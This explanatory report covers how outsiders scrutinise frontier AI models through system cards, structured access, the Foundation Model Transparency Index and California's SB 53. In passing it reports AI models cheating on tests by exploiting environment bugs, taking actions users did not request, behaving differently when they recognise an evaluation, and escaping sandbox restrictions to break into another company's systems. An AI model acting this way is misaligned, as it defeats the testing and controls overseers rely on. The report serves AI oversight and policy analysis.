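# Structured access and published disclosures: two ways for outsiders to examine AI models

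## Two ways for outsiders to examine an AI model

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by training on text and other data. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and study its inner workings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Academics, government institutes, nonprofit testers and customers who want to know what these models can do, and how safe they are, have to examine them without a copy of the weights.

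Outsiders can read published disclosures, which the developer releases to everyone. The most important of these is usually the system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that comes out with the model. Outsiders can also test the model themselves through structured access, which lets them use it under the developer's control, through an interface or in a secure room, without ever holding a copy. The two overlap because developers often summarise outsiders' tests in their system cards.

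### One question about GPT-5.6

Biosecurity specialists ask whether each strong new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An outsider could try to answer this by reading the developer's published disclosures or by testing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a small group of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026 and more broadly in July, illustrates both approaches.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model, Sol, "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI defines this as the level at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The rating is based largely on four tests of laboratory know-how, each with a pass mark that OpenAI derived from human experts' scores. Sol scored 55.5% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, above the 31% mark that represents roughly an 80th-percentile virologist.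 It scored 43.5% on questions about errors planted in published lab protocols, below the 54% mark. OpenAI counted three of the four tests as passed, suspected that two of them had become too easy to be informative, and chose High as a precaution. Sol fell short on all three tests that OpenAI ran for the next level, "Critical", at which a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat.

The card gives anyone a fair amount of detail for free, but readers cannot rephrase a question, look at the transcripts or rerun the troubleshooting test that OpenAI built from unpublished lab procedures. The card's safeguards section is a "public summary" of an internal report. OpenAI left out details that attackers could use, which is sensible, but readers cannot tell what else it left out.

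The tester was SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Before the model's release, SecureBio had access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes two concessions that ordinary customers do not get. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions, and it supplied a "railfree" variant of Sol, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Such a variant is more commonly called a helpful-only model.

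The second concession made a large difference. One SecureBio task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that print DNA to order. The launch candidate refused outright. The railfree variant found a method that beat a commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. A tester with only the launch candidate would have learned that the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

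OpenAI and SecureBio roughly agreed where they measured the same thing. OpenAI's 55.5% in virology came from a question set that SecureBio wrote, and SecureBio's own best score on its virology test was 53.5%. Their safeguard results differed more. OpenAI graded 94.3% of Sol's responses to its most severe biology prompts as "not unsafe". After the limited release, SecureBio ran its own safeguard test, BioTIER, and found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that 15 PhD-level specialists wrote the test's 542 prompts by hand, and that 249 of the prompts concern information a model should not give to anyone.

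The 66% does not refute the 94.3%, because the two tests used different prompts and scoring. A harmless answer that is not a refusal can still count as "not unsafe". OpenAI's figure also covers the model alone, without the monitors used in the finished product. Even so, someone who had read only the system card would have had a more favorable impression of the model. In the card, OpenAI summarizes SecureBio's capability scores but omits the 66%, perhaps only because SecureBio ran that test later.

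### Model cards and the origin of structured access

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for, how its makers tested it and how its error rates vary between groups of people. They had in mind a failure in commercial face recognition systems. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that these systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers went on to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which nobody outside the companies could have known from the documentation.

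One of the paper's two sample cards covers a smile detector and breaks down its results by age and gender. When the detector labels someone as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

When Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, they warned that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, intended or not. They also wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing to accompany the cards, which was in effect a request for something like structured access.

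Structured access began as a way to address a different problem, the misuse of AI models, which was the main concern of *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safety features, and the developer can never take the weights back. Publishing most of a model and withholding a piece doesn't help much either. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last bit of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, in which case they could use it without restriction.

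Shevlane's alternative was to let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, sets rules for use, watches for violations and cuts off users who break the rules. The main example was OpenAI's API for GPT-3, a predecessor of today's ChatGPT models.

The chapter presented outside scrutiny as a way to recover some of what is lost when weights stay private. Researchers could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short companion piece by Shevlane, paid more attention to scrutiny. It suggested that companies give researchers special logins with deeper access than customers get, along with checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. It also presented structured access as a foundation for external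 audits. Two years later, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) described structured access as an academic idea that had already shaped policy debate.

Because structured access was designed to restrict users, it also restricts auditors. Without outside rules, the company under examination decides who gets access and how much. Shevlane foresaw the complaint that this concentrates power in developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers.

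### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from security and software testing to describe how much of a model a tester can access.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. SecureBio tested Sol this way with biology questions. Testing a helpful-only model or an earlier checkpoint still counts as black-box, and so does reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because the tester sees more text but nothing other than text.

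Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or some control over them. Output probabilities are the simplest case. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token before picking one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-token answer 0.1% of the time. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 tries to bring that chance down to 5%. A tester who can see the probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single query.

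White-box access means full freedom to inspect and alter the model. The tester can see activations, which are the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and gradients, which measure how the output would shift if any of those numbers changed slightly. A tester checking whether any prompt can get past the model's refusals can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt bring it closer to doing so, while a black-box tester has to use trial and error.

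The borders between these categories are not firm. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, as white-box access. More recent work counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserves the white-box label for testers who can also change the mathematical objective used in training. The newer usage fits current practice better, because companies already sell fine-tuning through their APIs without exposing the weights. But readers learn little from a statement that an evaluator "had grey-box access" unless it also specifies what that access included.

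Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, regardless of how that system works internally. That seems right. The paper also describes the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong. The guarantee holds only if the tester queries the same model that the public will use and the model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but far too weak for a rigorous audit, and experiments have since tested that view.

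### Access, information and time

Besides sufficiently deep access to a model, an evaluator needs information about it and time to examine it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these three needs separately.

Information here means non-public material about training data, the set-up of the finished product, the company's internal tests and its safeguards. An evaluator who knows how much hazardous biology was in the training data has a better idea of where to probe. One who has seen the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, can tell whether a model fails to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it was instructed not to. The least detailed form of information is an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that some fact is true. OpenAI once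 gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. The most detailed form would be access to the full internal reports and transcripts.

What an evaluator can do with all this depends on how much time they have. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. Companies often allow much less time than that. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, it had the model for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. But longer windows tie up the company's staff and can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluator is still testing an old version.

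Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only variant, the chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | Minimal: system prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, though a good deal about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
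| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over sampling and the responses of safety filters | Substantial: adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and full access to safety filters | Comprehensive: adds full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data and rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or cases where the release decision depends on the results |

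The levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 days. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about what companies provide and acknowledge that actual practice may differ. As of January 2026, they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model, so AL3 was a proposal at the time. They thought every leading company could provide AL2.

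SecureBio's tests show why a single access level can mislead. For GPT-5.6, SecureBio had several checkpoints, a railfree variant and disabled filters, which is most of the model access that AL1 requires. For GPT-5.5, it had six weekdays, less than a third of the time that AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues say that a company can partly make up for a short window with richer information or deeper access, but they don't think one dimension can replace another. Their example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Even with complete documentation of the training data, a backdoor would be very hard to find by asking the model questions. Kembery and colleagues had raised a related worry that any scale of openness encourages people to assume that usefulness rises with access, when a component may be vital for one purpose and worthless for another.

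Companies have reasons to limit what outsiders can see. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a safety filter would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, monitored interfaces and on-site work can likely handle these risks. Much of their support comes from other industries, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, so this is more a reasonable expectation than a proven result.

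### Two kinds of evidence

A developer decides what goes into a system card and how to phrase it, even when reporting someone else's work. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected so much cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, that it did not regard the score as a robust measurement. OpenAI reports this in its system card, in a passage it labels as its own summary. It then says it believes the behaviour may reflect "improved instruction following" and training for persistence. That explanation may well be right, but it is the developer's interpretation of an outsider's finding, and it appears in the document that most people will consult.

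System cards can also include unfavourable results, so it would be a mistake to treat them as advertising. In the same card, OpenAI volunteers that Sol's biology refusals were slightly worse than GPT-5.5's and that Sol more often takes actions its user had not asked for. Unlike private testing, publication lets rivals, journalists and regulators all read the same statement, compare it with last year's and hold the company to it.

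An outsider who tests a model decides what to investigate. SecureBio says in its published principles that it will choose its own methods and ask for versions of a model without safety training. It keeps some of its tasks entirely private and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal from the public version, but they have no right to remove unfavourable findings.

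Those are good terms, but the developer still decides which version of the model the tester gets and for how long. Only a handful of evaluators ever see the transcripts, and some of what they find in biology is too dangerous to publish. Everyone else has to read about the results in another published document, and although its author is more independent, they still have to trust that author.

### Eight kinds of failure

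A method that catches one kind of problem can be useless against another. Eight kinds matter for comparing disclosure with testing.

1. A false or selective claim. The developer publishes something untrue, or gives only the figures that flatter the model.
2. An omitted test. The developer never checked for an important risk, or checked and did not report it. A reader will notice the gap only by knowing what to expect.
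3. An undetected dangerous capability. Someone did test for it and found nothing, although it was there. This is a false negative, and weak methods or too little time can each produce one.
4. Behaviour hidden in rare or recognised test conditions. The model misbehaves only in unusual circumstances, or behaves well because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol mentioned being under evaluation in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. As OpenAI concedes, the drop could mean that the model is less aware of tests or merely that its awareness is harder to see.
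5. A tested model that differs from the released one. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it relied on being told which of them represented the launch version.
6. A failure during training or internal deployment. The model causes harm while the company is still training it or using it for its own work, possibly long before outsiders know that it exists.
7. Poor company practice. Security is lax, or managers overrule a warning to meet a release date. Questions put to the model will not uncover this.
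8. Harm that appears only in real use. Some problems emerge only once large numbers of people rely on a system for purposes that its makers did not try out. The face recognition errors that led Mitchell and colleagues to propose model cards came to light in this way.

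## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what companies publish by choice

Between 2023 and 2025, AI developers largely decided for themselves what to publish about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few attempts to track those decisions from year to year. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as GPT or Llama, that companies build products on. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produces the index with researchers from Princeton, MIT and elsewhere.

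### How the index works

The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point apiece. In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the company's main model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

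The researchers have changed how they gather evidence with each edition. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they searched for public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies dispute the scores. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 developers to write their own reports, and 14 did. These reports could include information the companies had never published, and each company disclosed something new on about 17 indicators on average.

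For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to write a report. The researchers compiled reports on six others they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply, and received no score.

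For the six companies that did not write reports, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for public information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. A score of zero may therefore mean that a company published the information but nobody found it.

Two researchers score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Each company then sees its draft scores and can correct them or publish more, which raised the 2025 scores by almost ten points on average.

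### How OpenAI earned a point

The third indicator covers whether a company discloses the names of its web crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training data, and how website owners can opt out. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI gives the name as GPTBot. Site owners can keep it out by listing it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, or by blocking the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes for it. OpenAI got the point for this indicator.

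The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards this point for disclosing the opt-out method, including whether and how the crawler respects robots.txt. A company that admitted to ignoring the file might well earn the same point. To score this, the researchers don't test whether GPTBot obeys the file, nor do they consider a newspaper's possible objection that OpenAI should ask permission before taking its articles.

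This was OpenAI's only point on the 29 indicators about data and computing power. For the first of these, OpenAI wrote that its training data included public internet content, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The researchers gave this a zero because it did not make clear exactly how OpenAI had acquired the data. OpenAI disclosed nothing on most of the others. A company can earn some points without supplying the requested fact. For example, it gets the point on payments for licensed data if it states that its contracts forbid it to answer.

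### Scores and gaps

| Edition | Companies scored | Who supplied the evidence | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 | 14 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

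Companies reveal least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it. They earned 15% of the available points there, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. They also scored low on usage data (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact after release (29%).

The gaps in safety testing have more bearing on which failures outsiders can detect. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards work. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation.

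A company's total score is a poor guide to its safety reporting. OpenAI earned no points for computing power, but it earned 80% of the points for safeguards, as did IBM. IBM may also have less to protect, since it estimated that Granite 3 8B, a small model, cost about $10 million to build.

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy to commercial pressure, as AI has turned from a research field into a market. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and publishing findings about risks could help someone sue them. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. All developers face similar pressures, yet IBM earned all 34 points on inputs while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

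A company's customers may also affect how much it discloses. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask how it was made. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

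### Comparing the editions

Average scores rose sharply in 2024 and then fell steeply, but they are a poor measure of how much transparency changed either time. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, so the rise partly reflects real disclosures. But the researchers looked for the information themselves in 2023 and invited companies to supply it in 2024.

The drop in 2025 is even harder to interpret. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The mix of companies also changed. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall from 55 to 18.

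Comparing what a company disclosed on the same subject in different years is better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company disclosed the same information for its 2025 model. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Some companies clearly became more secretive, while IBM and Writer became more open under stricter criteria. The 17-point fall in the average doesn't measure the size of either change.

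Scores also depend on who designs the scale. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks and used language models for scoring. xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. The two projects looked at different versions of xAI's Grok model, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### Late and missing system cards

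Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised its lead on common benchmarks, but published no system card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It made similar pledges under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

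Three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google had labelled the model a preview and said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available, but the public could already use the model. Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments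 and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published its card for Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources, weeks after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model". xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August.

Both Google and xAI have since published cards for newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists dozens of them, including one dated October 13, 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. But the page gives only the date of each card's latest version, so readers can't tell from it whether a card came out on time. For example, it dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card June 27, 2025 and doesn't mention that the first version was late. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's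 *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Grok 4.6 is among the 28 models in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that compares companies' cards.

### Whether readers can judge the tests

A card published on time can still omit what readers need to interpret its results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. A developer should state, for example, how many questions a test contains, how human experts scored, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If some details could help an attacker, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test could score well if the developer described it fully.

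In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven by none. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described how it had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Results for individual tests were worse. In Google's report, no test even partly met more than five of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

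One of OpenAI's results shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version that it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so OpenAI was not hiding anything. Still, readers of the o3 report would probably have concluded that the model had made no progress in a potentially dangerous skill, and someone had to test the models again to correct that impression.

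In Google's case, readers could fill the gap themselves. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own other models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. (For the virology test, the human scores came from the harder version, which flatters the model.)

Three people who had all helped write STREAM made these assessments, though they sent them to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6, which includes pass marks for biology tests, is consistent with that impression. But *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists withheld prompts, missing instructions for graders and unexplained thresholds as typical gaps in published safety claims.

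### The case for voluntary publication

Voluntary publication takes little work compared with arranging access for outside testers. Companies had four weeks to answer the index's 100 questions, with up to two more on request, and IBM earned 95 points. For most companies, the larger drawback is probably exposure to competitors and lawsuits. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about how much they used.

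Publication also reaches people whom a company would not have chosen as testers. Reed and colleagues did not need Google's permission to look up the missing human scores. The British lawmakers tried to hold Google to its public promises. It is unclear how much this achieved, because Google had said within days of the launch that a card was coming, and its pledges were voluntary.

The scores best support the argument that publication makes missing information visible. With a fixed list of questions, anyone can see that all 13 companies failed to report the overlap between their tests and their training data. Sometimes this attention leads companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protect their models' weights from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the index prompted some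 of them to.

A company can also stop taking part at any time. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This is one argument for laws that require public disclosure, such as California's SB 53.

### Failures caught and missed

Of the eight kinds of failure, published disclosures best exposed omitted tests, such as Gemini's missing card and the unreported overlap with training data. They only partly exposed selective claims. Readers with a checklist could see that Google had left out human scores, but a false statement could earn the same point in the index as a true one. A genuine score can also mislead, as Meta's leaderboard result for Llama 4 did.

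SecureBio's repeat testing, not disclosure, revealed o3's progress in virology. Neither the index nor STREAM could have uncovered behaviour that a model hides during tests, or an unreported failure during training or internal deployment. STREAM asks developers to name the exact version they tested, but readers cannot confirm that it matches the released one.

Disclosures also revealed little about what companies did in practice. The index records whether a company has published a whistleblower policy, for example, but not whether managers respect it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, partly because little information is public. Outsiders could also see little of any harm from real use, because companies publish little about who uses their models and for what.

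## California's SB 53 and other laws that require publication

In September 2025, California became the first US state to turn promises like Google's into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's rules go further on testing.

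### Who must publish, and what

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Most of the law applies only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

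SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. This definition would not cover the face recognition errors that led to model cards.

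Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, its safeguards, the security of its weights, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must describe its approach to outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. It can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

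The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes a stricter draft that would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The final law contains neither requirement.

A company that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a transparency report no later than the release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

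Under these rules, Google probably could not have waited three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish its model card, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a public "preview" appears to count. But the law requires only summaries, so Google's short card might have satisfied it if Google had published the card on time.

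### What only the state sees

Some of the most useful information goes to the state and not to the public.

| Information | What the public can see | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The document, minus redactions | The same |
| Transparency report | The document, minus redactions | The same |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Nothing | Summaries, normally every three months |
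| Critical safety incidents | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2027 | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower reports | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2027 | Individual reports |

The summaries of internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They matter because a company may use a model in its own work for months before publishing a system card. But a company can propose any reasonable schedule for sending them. The law also requires only "a summary of any assessment", so a company that does little assessment will not have much to report.

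Companies must report critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly, to the same office. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it meets the law's definition of catastrophic. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to request them.

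Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state.

The whistleblower rules in the second half of the law (LegiScan's *CA SB53*) give the state another way to learn what a company has left out. A company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses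 it monthly updates.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts protected employees in general. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which still protects employees who report legal violations.

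The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy several laws at once. It serves as the company's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its safety framework in the EU.

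OpenAI defines three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The second tier for weapons closely matches the "High" rating that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and has not yet set any for manipulation of the public.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's promises. The company has promised to publish a changelog of material updates to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anyone can save a copy of the framework now, compare it with a later version and see whether the changelog explains the differences. OpenAI decides which updates are material, but readers can point to a change and dispute that judgment.

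Other statements are impossible to check by reading. In a table of security measures, OpenAI writes, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means that models run in a sealed-off environment with limited ways to send anything out. To confirm this, an outsider would have to see how OpenAI configures its systems, who can grant exceptions and whether a model can find a way around the restrictions. Even if the statement is true, it might not be very reassuring. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

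Much of the framework commits OpenAI to very little. For example, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", but doesn't have to. Since SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer would prefer this kind of wording. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework as a separate document and explains that the practices in it sometimes go beyond legal requirements. In court, OpenAI might argue that only the document it wrote to comply with SB 53 is binding.

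### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

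OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk accompanies long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and had added a clarification to the model's system card. It said the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

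Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

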